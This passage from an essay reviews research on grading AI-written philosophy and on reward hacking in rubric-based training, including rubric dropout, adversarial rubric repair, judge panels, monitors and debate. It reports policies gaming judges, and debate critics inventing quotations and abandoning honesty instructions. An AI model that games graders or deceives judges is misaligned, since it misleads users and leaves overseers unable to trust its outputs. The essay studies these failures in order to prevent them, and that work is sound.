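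The ratings themselves are better evidence. After discussing their disagreements at length, the raters were within 0.3 of each other on nearly all the critiques that had divided them. In one case, they largely agreed about the strength of a critique but held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. Such agreement must be possible if people are to judge an argument separately from its conclusion. But the paper mentions only one such case, and hours of discussion are impractical during training.

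Raters also can't always assess a critique without taking a view on the conclusion. If a position openly depends on a disputed claim, such as that God exists, and a critique simply denies it, the rater has to take a view on whether God exists. For critiques that appeal to intuition, the rubric requires raters to combine their own reaction with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive. This is sensible, but it makes the rating partly a prediction of what people will find convincing.

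The quality of a critique can also depend on who reads it. One position is that the state should move households, if necessary, to give every district the same ethnic mix as the country. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Anyone proposing such a policy has probably thought of that, so it is unclear how much the critique should reduce their confidence. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, and this was one of the few large disagreements that the discussion didn't resolve.

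Raters can also agree and still be wrong. One person, Cooper, rated nearly every critique in the dataset, and the few others used the same rubric and worked out their differences with her. If they all had the same blind spot, it would look like agreement. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Adding more philosophers would help only if they had different blind spots. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai recalls repeatedly accusing academic philosophers as a group of being overconfident in their reasoning. This is one person's opinion, but if it is right, a larger panel from the same profession would be overconfident too. Raters from other philosophical traditions would provide a better test.

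The ratings can still clearly identify many bad arguments, such as the attack on Aunt Dahlia's first premise. But they can't show how often the experts would accept a bad argument that a policy had written to suit their tastes, because nobody has trained a policy against these experts.

### Knowledge that nobody can verify

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people know a great deal they can't directly verify. We know that stars go on existing after they have moved beyond the visible universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false evidence of a long past. Philosophers have also learned things that weren't obvious, such as that logical positivism is false. Serious thinkers once accepted its claim that a statement has meaning only if it is verifiable or true by definition.

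Evolution favored a general ability to reason, and some philosophical ability came along with it, even though people weren't selected for correct opinions about topics like logical positivism. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that developers who aim directly at philosophical ability should be able to do at least as well as evolution did, and puts the probability at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

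A skeptic could answer that we know moral truths only because they are facts about our own attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain what we know about other subjects, since whether God exists doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. And if moral truths were facts about what we would value under certain conditions, an AI system could investigate them more easily.

These are good reasons to reject the extreme view that nobody can tell good philosophy from bad, but they are less reassuring about training. Philosophers turned against logical positivism over decades, and its critics could take as long as they liked to notice that its verification principle is neither verifiable nor true by definition. A grader usually reads an essay once, so training relies on quick verdicts about new arguments, which can be unreliable even if people have philosophical knowledge.

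Bentham's Bulldog also argues that recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, did excellent work that they couldn't have done themselves. This seems right, and it gives a grader some ability to reward work better than its own. But a grader used in training also has to recognize bad philosophy, and recognizing that Parfit is good doesn't show that it can. The untrained Qwen judge might well have given Parfit top marks, but it was generous even to worthless critiques.

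The essay concedes that equally skillful reasoning might lead to different conclusions, so that the ideal Kantian would be neither better nor worse as a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. It also concedes that careful reflection might only make a person's beliefs consistent with each other, without correcting any mistaken starting points. In either case, a grader could judge reasoning perfectly and still not push the policy toward true conclusions. It would at least push the policy away from fallacies, which is most of what protection against sophistry requires.

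### Able to do philosophy but not disposed to

Carlsmith is more confident that advanced AI systems will be able to do what he calls human-like philosophy, meaning the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He expects systems that surpass us at everything else to surpass us at this too. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

Philosophy's vulnerability to bad grading is largely a problem of the policy's disposition. A policy that can tell a sound argument from an unsound one may still write the unsound one if it scores higher, much as the assistants in the simulated shop misinformed customers while apparently keeping track of the facts. So more capable models wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, though they could become better judges.

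Carlsmith also considers the possibility that some philosophical questions have no objectively correct answer. For example, there may be several equally legitimate ways to extend our moral views to the use of pigs in medical experiments, and we may still care which one an AI system chooses. Even then, an argument can mislead people, who may approve of it when they first read it and withdraw their approval once they notice that a word has changed its meaning. Training on grades rewards the initial approval, whereas Carlsmith's standard is what people would still endorse after reflection.

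Asking people what they would endorse doesn't always help. Carlsmith describes a system that can predict how people's answers will change depending on how it presents a question. The answer they give then reflects the system's choice of presentation. A policy trained on approval has an incentive to find the presentation that gets the most approval.

He is concerned about philosophical errors that would be hard to reverse, including mistakes about what counts as manipulating someone. He doesn't think every philosophical error is a disaster. People get along well without knowing whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and in many cases a system that is unsure could ask.

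### Good arguments, badly selected

Even if graders could rate every argument accurately, an essay made of good arguments could still mislead its readers. Suppose there are ten independent arguments about whether we can wrong the dead, five on each side. Each one in favor should double a reader's odds that we can, and each one against should halve them. A reader who starts out undecided and hears all ten should end up undecided. But if the same reader hears only the five in favor and takes them for the whole case, they will multiply their odds by 32 and become 97% confident, even though none of the five contains a mistake or claims more than it should.

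A one-sided essay should hardly change the mind of a reader who knows that the writer could have found five equally good arguments for the other side. Readers seldom know this, and they can't learn it from a score for each argument. Cooper and colleagues' raters assess one critique of one position at a time, so a judge that reproduced their ratings perfectly would have no basis for marking the essay down. Cooper and colleagues also argue that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions, but it can do so only if the arguments are a fair sample of those available.

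A rubric can require the essay to answer the strongest objection to its thesis. This helps if the grader has learned enough about the debate to detect when the policy presents a weaker objection as the strongest. A model grader trained on the literature may be quite good at this for a famous question, perhaps better than most people. But if the question is new, nobody has collected the objections yet, so the grader would have to generate them itself.

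Training could also determine which thesis the model defends. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher scores to essays arguing that we can wrong the dead, perhaps because more of the essays in its training data take that side. The model will then learn to defend that side almost every time, and to do it competently. Bentham's Bulldog suggests treating agreement between different AI systems as a sign that they are right. But if their developers had trained them against judges with the same bias, they would agree whether or not the answer was true.

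## Making graders harder to exploit

A judge can misapply a criterion, and a rubric can leave out something important. Researchers have proposed ways to fix both problems while keeping a model as the grader. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit, but it costs more and can't apply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. The other fixes change which criteria count, how their scores are combined, when they are written, or how many judges apply them.

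### Dropping criteria at random

A policy keeps opening its answers with a tidy summary because the rubric rewards "well-organized" at every training step. Yang and colleagues make that reward unreliable with rubric dropout, which works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge grades each one on every criterion.
2. The program picks a random share of the criteria to ignore, usually about 30% or 50%, and always keeps at least three.
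3. Each answer's reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it satisfied. All 16 answers lose the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable.
4. At the next training step, the program makes a new random selection.

The invented rubric for promises to the dead has five criteria, so dropping any two gives ten possible short rubrics. If the judge detects the equivocation in Essay B, the sound but less complete Essay A wins on one short rubric, ties on four and loses on five. If the judge misses the equivocation, Essay A ties on one short rubric and loses on the other nine. Essay A loses on the full rubric in both cases.

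Dropout doesn't change which essay is ahead on average over many selections, but it adds noise to the rewards, especially for essays whose lead depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts more than it slows general improvement, though they offer this only as an intuition.

They tested the policies on medical and science questions outside the training data, using a stronger judge from another company. The table gives average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

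| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The gain in medicine is fragile. A second run of the same 4B policy with 50% dropout averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because dropout helped at every size and both rates, though each figure comes from a single run.

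Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without dropout, the 8B science policy lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600. With 50% dropout, it lost 16.4 points. Rates between 30% and 50% generally worked best. At 60%, the medical score fell below the score without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

With 50% dropout, the 8B science policy satisfied 55.9% of criteria that asked for a comparison, up from 41.9%, and 64.8% of those about limitations, up from 52.4%. The rate for criteria that asked for examples rose by only about 4 points. This is encouraging because comparisons and limitations are closer to what a philosophy essay needs than examples are.

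Long rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all ask for clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one of them remains seven times in eight. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in their main comparisons.

Rubric dropout mainly limits the damage from judge error by making it harder for a policy to rely on one criterion that the judge applies too generously. It can't fill gaps in the rubric because it only removes criteria.

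### Criteria that count only together

Dropout also doesn't change how a rubric adds up points, so an essay can still make up for a broken argument with points from other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria and giving credit for a group only if a response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause naming something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

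On the invented rubric, we could put "states its thesis", "gives two reasons" and the criterion against equivocation in one group, and the two criteria about objections in another. Essay A, the sound one, would then score 0.6. Essay B would score 0.4 if the judge noticed the equivocation, but still 1.0 if the judge missed it.

The paper trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and graded it on physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1, ordinary rubric training lowered this to 26.0, and training with grouped criteria and failure clauses reached 36.8. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so adding up points was part of the problem. Even the full method left well over half of the loss.

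### Attacking a rubric before training

Writing a criterion against a specific equivocation requires somebody to foresee the bad argument. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Rubric Armor*. One model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a deliberate defect. If the answer gets full marks, another model checks that the defect is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse. A third model then revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the changes. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

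In one of their examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks where the answer places the city.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a model favored the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics had hardly more criteria than the originals, so the gain didn't come from longer checklists.

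The researchers then trained three small policies with the rubrics. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. The method addresses gaps in the rubric, but it depends on a model to recognize the defects. If that model doesn't detect that an essay equivocates on "interests", the attack counts as a failure and the rubric stays unchanged. *Rubric Armor* acknowledges that such errors can pass into the repaired rubric.

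### Rubrics for questions without an answer

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) test rubrics but don't repair them. They wrote 169 tasks that each supply a few documents and demand a conclusion the documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain why the conclusion isn't supported. For each task, a certificate lists what an honest answer must say and what it must not claim. A model that hasn't seen the certificate writes a rubric, and an attacker then writes the answer it expects to score best on that rubric. The rubric fails if this answer violates the certificate but scores at least as well as an honest one.

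One task required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no trials of prevention. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant a probability of zero. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks, and between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics failed. On 45 harder tasks the range was 36% to 98%, but the researchers had chosen those tasks because at least two of three models had already failed on them. Rubrics that followed the certificates never failed on the 45 tasks, so failure was avoidable. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly, lowering Claude Opus 5's failure rate from 36% to 22% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 67% to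 49%.

These rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers for violations. When only the checker changed, the failure rate for one set of 45 rubrics and attacks was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test finds gaps in rubrics, but it can't measure precisely how common they are.

A philosophy rubric could easily have this kind of gap. A criterion such as "reaches a definite verdict" would reward an essay for firmly concluding that the dead have interests, even if its arguments supported only a tentative view. Testing for this gap would require a certificate of what the arguments do and don't support. Such a certificate is much harder to write when there is no fixed set of documents and philosophers disagree about the answer.

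### Adding criteria during training

Another approach adds criteria to the rubric as the policy's tricks appear during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had a model compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version or of the policy before training. The model identified differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into new criteria. Comparing eight pairs of answers per prompt produced about eight new criteria, which counted toward the reward along with the original ones.

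On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, the trained policy won 55.0% of comparisons, up from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics. Correcting for length shrank the gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so longer answers may account for much of it. On a multiple-choice science test, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

New criteria can fill gaps that nobody foresaw, and some, such as criteria about causal reasoning and uncertainty, would be relevant to philosophy. But the model comparing the essays has to detect what is wrong with them. If the equivocation is smoother in the new essays than in the old ones, the model might add a criterion that rewards smoothness.

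Developers can also add penalties for known tricks. *Rubric Dropout* describes an earlier method, RIFL, that adds the same set of penalties to every rubric. Length is the easiest to penalize because a program can measure it without a judge. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that 42.9% of one medical policy's answers reached a 4,000-character limit. A length penalty during training cut this to 0.2%, and the policy's score rose slightly.

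Such penalties can address gaps in the rubric and weaknesses of the judge, but only for tricks that somebody has already identified. Rezaei and colleagues added a fixed list of general requirements to human-written rubrics and got mixed results, clearly worse than those from criteria drawn from the policy's own answers. In philosophy, a penalty on unsupported claims that begin with "clearly" might just teach the policy to write "it is evident that" instead.

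### Judges from different companies

These rubric changes don't correct a judge that misreads an argument, but a second judge might if it makes different mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a small policy with pairs of judges from different companies, all using the same rubrics. Their best method first averages the possible ratings from 1 to 5 for each judge, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and gives the more certain judge more weight. A judge that puts all its probability on one rating gets a weight of 1, and a judge split evenly between 2 and 4 gets 0.5.

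The program then looks for strong disagreement, which in medicine meant a gap of more than 1.2 points. It replaces the reward of each disputed answer with the average of the group's other answers, so the policy learns nothing from that answer. The medical results were as follows:

| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
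| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges without dropping disputed answers was worse than using the better judge alone. Dropping those answers helped, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. On a subset of the medical questions, the average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with about 2% of answers dropped, and 0.330 with 5% dropped. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would hurt and dropping 5% would help, so much of this variation may be chance. In science, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

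GPT-4o-mini also graded the medical test, which could have favored policies trained with it. But a judge from another company ranked the same pair first.

A panel addresses judge error but doesn't fix gaps in the rubric. Suppose one judge detects the equivocation in Essay B, the other misses it, and the program drops the essay because their ratings differ too much. The policy then gets no reward for the equivocation, which is an improvement, but it gets no penalty either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in medicine, where the filter may discard answers that only one judge correctly identified as unsafe.

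### An agent that reads the training logs

Developers who can't prevent reward hacking could still stop training when it begins. One warning sign, the self-internalization gap, is calculated from the policy's own probabilities alone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes a language-model agent that reads the training log. The agent sees the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics from each step, but isn't told which bias the researchers planted in the judge. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut the policy has learned, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the step when it emerged.

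The paper tested the agent on the six runs in which a planted bias had led to hacking. The best version detected hacking in all six. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and that version's estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in all six, but their estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed hacking in three of the six.

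These results are promising, but they don't measure false alarms, because every run in the comparison contained hacking. The planted shortcuts, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself, were also easy to count once the agent had guessed them. In philosophy essays, the agent could probably detect a growing use of "must", like the one in the moral dilemmas experiment. Equivocation would be much harder to find, because each essay may equivocate on a different word, and the agent would have to follow every argument. The agent can detect effects of both judge error and rubric gaps, but it doesn't fix either.

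### Mistakes that all the judges make

If two judges each miss 20% of equivocations and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same one only 4% of the time. If the same equivocations are hard for both, they may miss the same 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. Judges from different companies may still have learned from much of the same writing. In the medical and science runs, a weak judge and a strong one made very different numbers of mistakes but nearly the same kinds.

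None of these repairs corrects an error that the training judge shares with the reference judge. If both accept a fallacy, dropout still rewards it, a panel shows no disagreement about it, and RubricArmor's quality check approves it. The researchers wouldn't notice either, because the reference judge would score the fallacy as good work. Even in *ImpossibleRubrics*, where three different models checked the answers, Qin and colleagues warn that all three used the same certificates, so their agreement doesn't prove them right.

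An answer key can expose shared errors, as on the multiple-choice science test, but philosophy rarely has one. Fine-tuning a judge on expert ratings adds judgment from outside the models, but it helps only with mistakes the experts recognize.

None of the papers on these repairs reports a test on philosophical or other argumentative writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest, with policies trained for general and creative writing. Before training, its 4-billion-parameter policy scored 49.2 on a general writing test. Training raised the score to 64.6 without grouped criteria and to 67.1 with them.

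Ordinary rubric training didn't seem to damage writing as it had medical advice. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's writing in fewer than 2% of comparisons, but both usually preferred its medical answers. Writing may be less vulnerable to this kind of training, but the judges may also have rewarded polish, and these tests don't measure whether an argument is sound.

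## Rewarding something other than how convincing an argument is

Even with repaired rubrics and better panels of judges, a policy still earns its reward by writing essays that judges score highly. Other proposals change what the reward depends on by adding an opponent that attacks the essay, a program that checks its logic, or a test of whether the model's beliefs are coherent. A few more have only been sketched, and nobody seems to have tried them.

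### An opponent who looks for flaws

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a judge and each tries to win. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, because an opponent can show the judge where a false one goes wrong. A judge reading an essay on promises to the dead might overlook a change in the meaning of "interests". An opponent could quote the two sentences that use the word differently, and the judge would only have to compare them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes this as turning a large problem into a smaller one that is easier to check.

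Debate gives an opponent an incentive to expose bad arguments, but the judge's verdict still decides the reward, so the incentive to be convincing remains.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text the judges couldn't read, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak or mixed benefits when the judge had all the information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting the hidden text, not from better checking. A philosophy judge can read the whole essay, so the less encouraging results are more relevant.

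Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. Adding a critic clearly helped in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. With a critic, these judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

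Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check the first condition for philosophy before training. On LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques, GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at ranking objections, so it might have been a useful critic for a GPT-4o judge. The second condition is harder to meet, because when a critic's objection is that an essay equivocates, the judge has to go back and compare the two uses of the word.

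Debate seems to help people somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics. Participants without expertise chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. They started below chance partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. When a single model argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

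Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had copies of the same model discuss their verdicts in panels. Outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

### Training the writer and the critic together

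Those experiments used debate to help a judge, but didn't train the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its debaters, and its judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training an advocate with no opponent produced no such gain.

A larger test came from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. In one role, the model wrote a solution. In the other, it wrote a critique of that solution. A weaker judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favored the solution, the writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key, but in these debate runs they used it only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they also trained policies on the judge's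 verdicts alone and on the answer key. The best results on problems outside the training set were as follows:

| Model | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge model, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Policy trained on the judge's verdicts alone | 72.6% |
| Policy trained with a critic | 74.7% |
| Policy trained on the answer key | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about two points, but its effect on later training matters more. Without a critic, the policy's accuracy soon began to fall while its reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability would be valuable in philosophy, where developers have no answer key for judging when to stop training.

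But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then the critic used bold type and capital letters, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations from the solution. Some versions of its instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got more reward for attacking them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches debaters to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

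In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. They think it is acceptable for the critic to lie, because the developer only wants good solutions and discards the critiques after training. They admit that the critic's actual tactics don't inspire confidence.

A dishonest critic would probably do more harm in philosophy than in mathematics, where the right answer is usually still a writer's best protection against false criticism. A philosophy writer could protect itself by being too vague to refute, or by avoiding any thesis with a famous objection. The judge might also accept worthless objections. Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to the failed attack on Aunt Dahlia's first premise, which is the kind of text a debate critic would write.

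The writer and the critic in the DeepMind experiment were also the same model, so the model keeps what it learned from writing critiques even if the critiques are discarded. If debate training rewarded false objections in philosophy, the model would learn sophistry as a critic from training meant to prevent it as a writer.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the answer key. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, so arguing for the truth wasn't easy even in mathematics. They caution that in subjective fields a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

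### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate works best when the critic can point to a mistake, which can be hard in philosophy. Philosophers who reject Anselm's argument for the existence of God, for example, disagree about which step is wrong. In a longer argument, the mistake can be even harder to locate.

Suppose an essay reaches a false conclusion in 100 steps. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither the writer nor the critic can tell which. A critic that picks a step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. It can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could make the same objection to a sound 100-step argument, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A policy could learn to write such arguments because they win, even if it can't locate the errors in them.

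*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this by letting the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each one, and the prover then has to show that an estimate is wrong. The estimator could assign 99% to each of 100 smaller claims. If they were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37%. A prover who doesn't know which claim is false can't show which estimate is too high or too low.

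The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation as the prover. It also proves that an honest prover can always win, provided the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the estimates don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The chain of 100 steps is very unstable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. The method rejects a correct argument that has no stable version.

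Under this rule, a philosophy essay with five independent reasons for its thesis would do better than one with a long chain of reasoning. That preference is often sensible, but it would count against sound arguments that need many steps. Another limitation is that the guarantees, like those sought in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), concern mathematical models of debate in which the debaters can eventually reduce a dispute to something the judge can check. A philosophical dispute may instead come down to a question whose answer no judge can look up, such as whether the dead have interests.

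Long exchanges are also hard to follow. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) had four older models rank the arguments in scenes from the jury drama *Twelve Angry Men*. It compared their rankings with those from a formula that scores each argument by the arguments that support and attack it. With the most detailed instructions, the average correlation was 0.43 for 11 arguments, but 0.28 for 33 and 0.33 for 39. The formula isn't ground truth, and current models may do better. Still, a judge that loses track of which argument an objection addresses can't reliably reward the right side.

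### Proofs and reconstructed arguments

A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises once someone has written the argument in logical symbols. The result doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the argument.

In *Argunauts Training Phase III*, Betz (2025) used such checks to train an 8-billion-parameter model to analyze other people's arguments. In one task, the model reads a passage, lists the premises and conclusion of its argument, and translates them into logical formulas. A program then checks that the formulas are well formed, that the conclusion follows, and that every premise is needed.

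One passage says that Super PACs, American groups that can raise unlimited money for political campaigns, are reshaping elections and giving their donors more power. It concludes that the power of organized moneyed interests is growing. This doesn't strictly follow, so the sample solution adds a premise, roughly that if such groups reshape elections and strengthen their donors, the power of moneyed interests is growing. This makes the argument valid, and it passes.

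The added premise is useful because it exposes a hidden assumption, which a reader can then reject. But this method can make any argument valid. For example, someone might argue that the dead have interests because people visit graves. Adding the premise "if people visit graves, then the dead have interests" lets the argument pass the logic check but doesn't improve it. A policy rewarded only for validity would soon learn to add such premises to every argument.

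Betz expected reward hacking and used about 40 checks, including whether the parts of an analysis agreed with each other. About 40 more scores measured qualities beyond correctness, such as whether the premises fit the source text. At first, Betz's model could not reconstruct arguments in logic. It began to succeed after about 20 of 128 rounds of training, but it never learned some of the hardest combined tasks.

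The improvement didn't carry over well to ordinary conversation. When Betz asked the trained model to reconstruct an argument that school uniforms reduce crime, it listed three premises about bullying and belonging, then the conclusion about crime. When asked how the premises supported the conclusion, it fluently explained a link that the premises didn't contain. This is only one conversation with a small model, but it suggests that training a model to pass logic checks may not stop it from defending bad arguments in prose.

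Whether formal checking catches an equivocation depends on how the argument is translated into logic. If the policy uses one symbol for both meanings of "interests" in the invented Essay B, the program accepts the proof, and the equivocation becomes a false or doubtful premise. If the policy uses two symbols, the conclusion no longer follows, and the program catches the mistake. Somebody still has to judge whether the translation is fair.

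Moral philosophers have also used formal proofs to show that attractive principles conflict. In 2000, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no way of ranking populations can satisfy a certain set of plausible conditions. Language models could search for such results quickly, and programs could check them. But a valid proof doesn't tell us which condition to give up. The same is true of a much simpler example:

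1. We can wrong only those who are able to have experiences.
2. The dead are not able to have experiences.
3. We can wrong the dead.

Any two of these three claims imply that the third is false, which gives us three short, valid proofs. One concludes that we can't wrong the dead, another that the dead have experiences, and the last that we can wrong someone who can't have experiences. A program that checks validity would give all three full marks.

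A reward for valid proofs could also produce many uninteresting ones. A policy could define a key term so that the conclusion follows immediately, or prove a special case of a known theorem. A judge would then have to decide which proofs were interesting and which premises were plausible, and the policy could learn to please that judge. Some readers might also trust an essay more because it contains a correct proof, even if its premises are no more plausible.

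### Coherent beliefs

A model could also be rewarded for having consistent beliefs. ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, asks separate copies of a model related questions and checks whether their answers are consistent. It could supply this reward, although Cooper and colleagues built it for measurement, not training.

One of its rules is that a claim must be at least as probable as the same claim combined with another:

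$$P(A) \geq P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, because whenever both are true, each is true. If a model gives "we can wrong the dead" a probability of 40% in one conversation, and in another gives 55% to the combination of that claim and "breaking a promise to the dead wrongs them", it has made a mistake. We can tell this without knowing whether anyone can wrong the dead.

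ACCoRD contains almost 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, about probabilities or preferences. Models wrote them, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved by hand. Cooper and colleagues say that inconsistent answers are good evidence that we can't, by default, trust a model's reasoning on those questions.

Consistent answers are a much weaker reason to trust it. A model that gives A 90% and the combination 80% satisfies the rule, and so does one that gives them 10% and 5%, yet at least one of them is badly wrong about the dead. The policy trained on moral dilemmas likewise became more consistent without showing better judgment.

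Some measures of consistency reward absurd beliefs. *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset about beliefs and reasoning, measures how often a model that believes an inference's premises also believes its conclusion. A model that believed every statement would get a perfect score. Likewise, a model that gave every claim a probability of 50% would never violate the rule about combined claims. A wider range of constraints would catch these cases, but no set of consistency constraints can distinguish a true view from a false one that is also coherent.

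A consistency test could still help to detect equivocation. A developer could ask separate copies of the policy whether they accept each premise of an essay, first with "interests" replaced throughout by "what is good for a person", and then by "what the person wanted". If the policy rejected at least one premise under each reading, its essay would depend on the ambiguity. This would work well as a test, but rewarding the policy for passing it might only teach it to say that it accepts the premises.

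### Penalizing persuasion toward wrong answers

A more direct proposal is to train a model to be convincing only when it is right. People would rate its answers as usual, but on questions with known answers, their approval of a wrong answer would count against the model.

In a simple version, an evaluator accepts an answer with probability $a$. The policy earns $a$ if the answer is right and loses $ka$ if it is wrong. If the policy's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

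$$a\,[\,p - k(1-p)\,]$$

With $k = 1$, this is positive when $p$ is above one half. The policy then does best by being as convincing as possible when it is probably right and as unconvincing as possible when it is probably wrong. With $k = 3$, being convincing raises its expected reward only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Training this way would reward the policy for presenting a weak case as weak.

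The closest evidence is the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less when training rewarded correct answers. But the experiment didn't penalize persuasion, so it is only indirect support.

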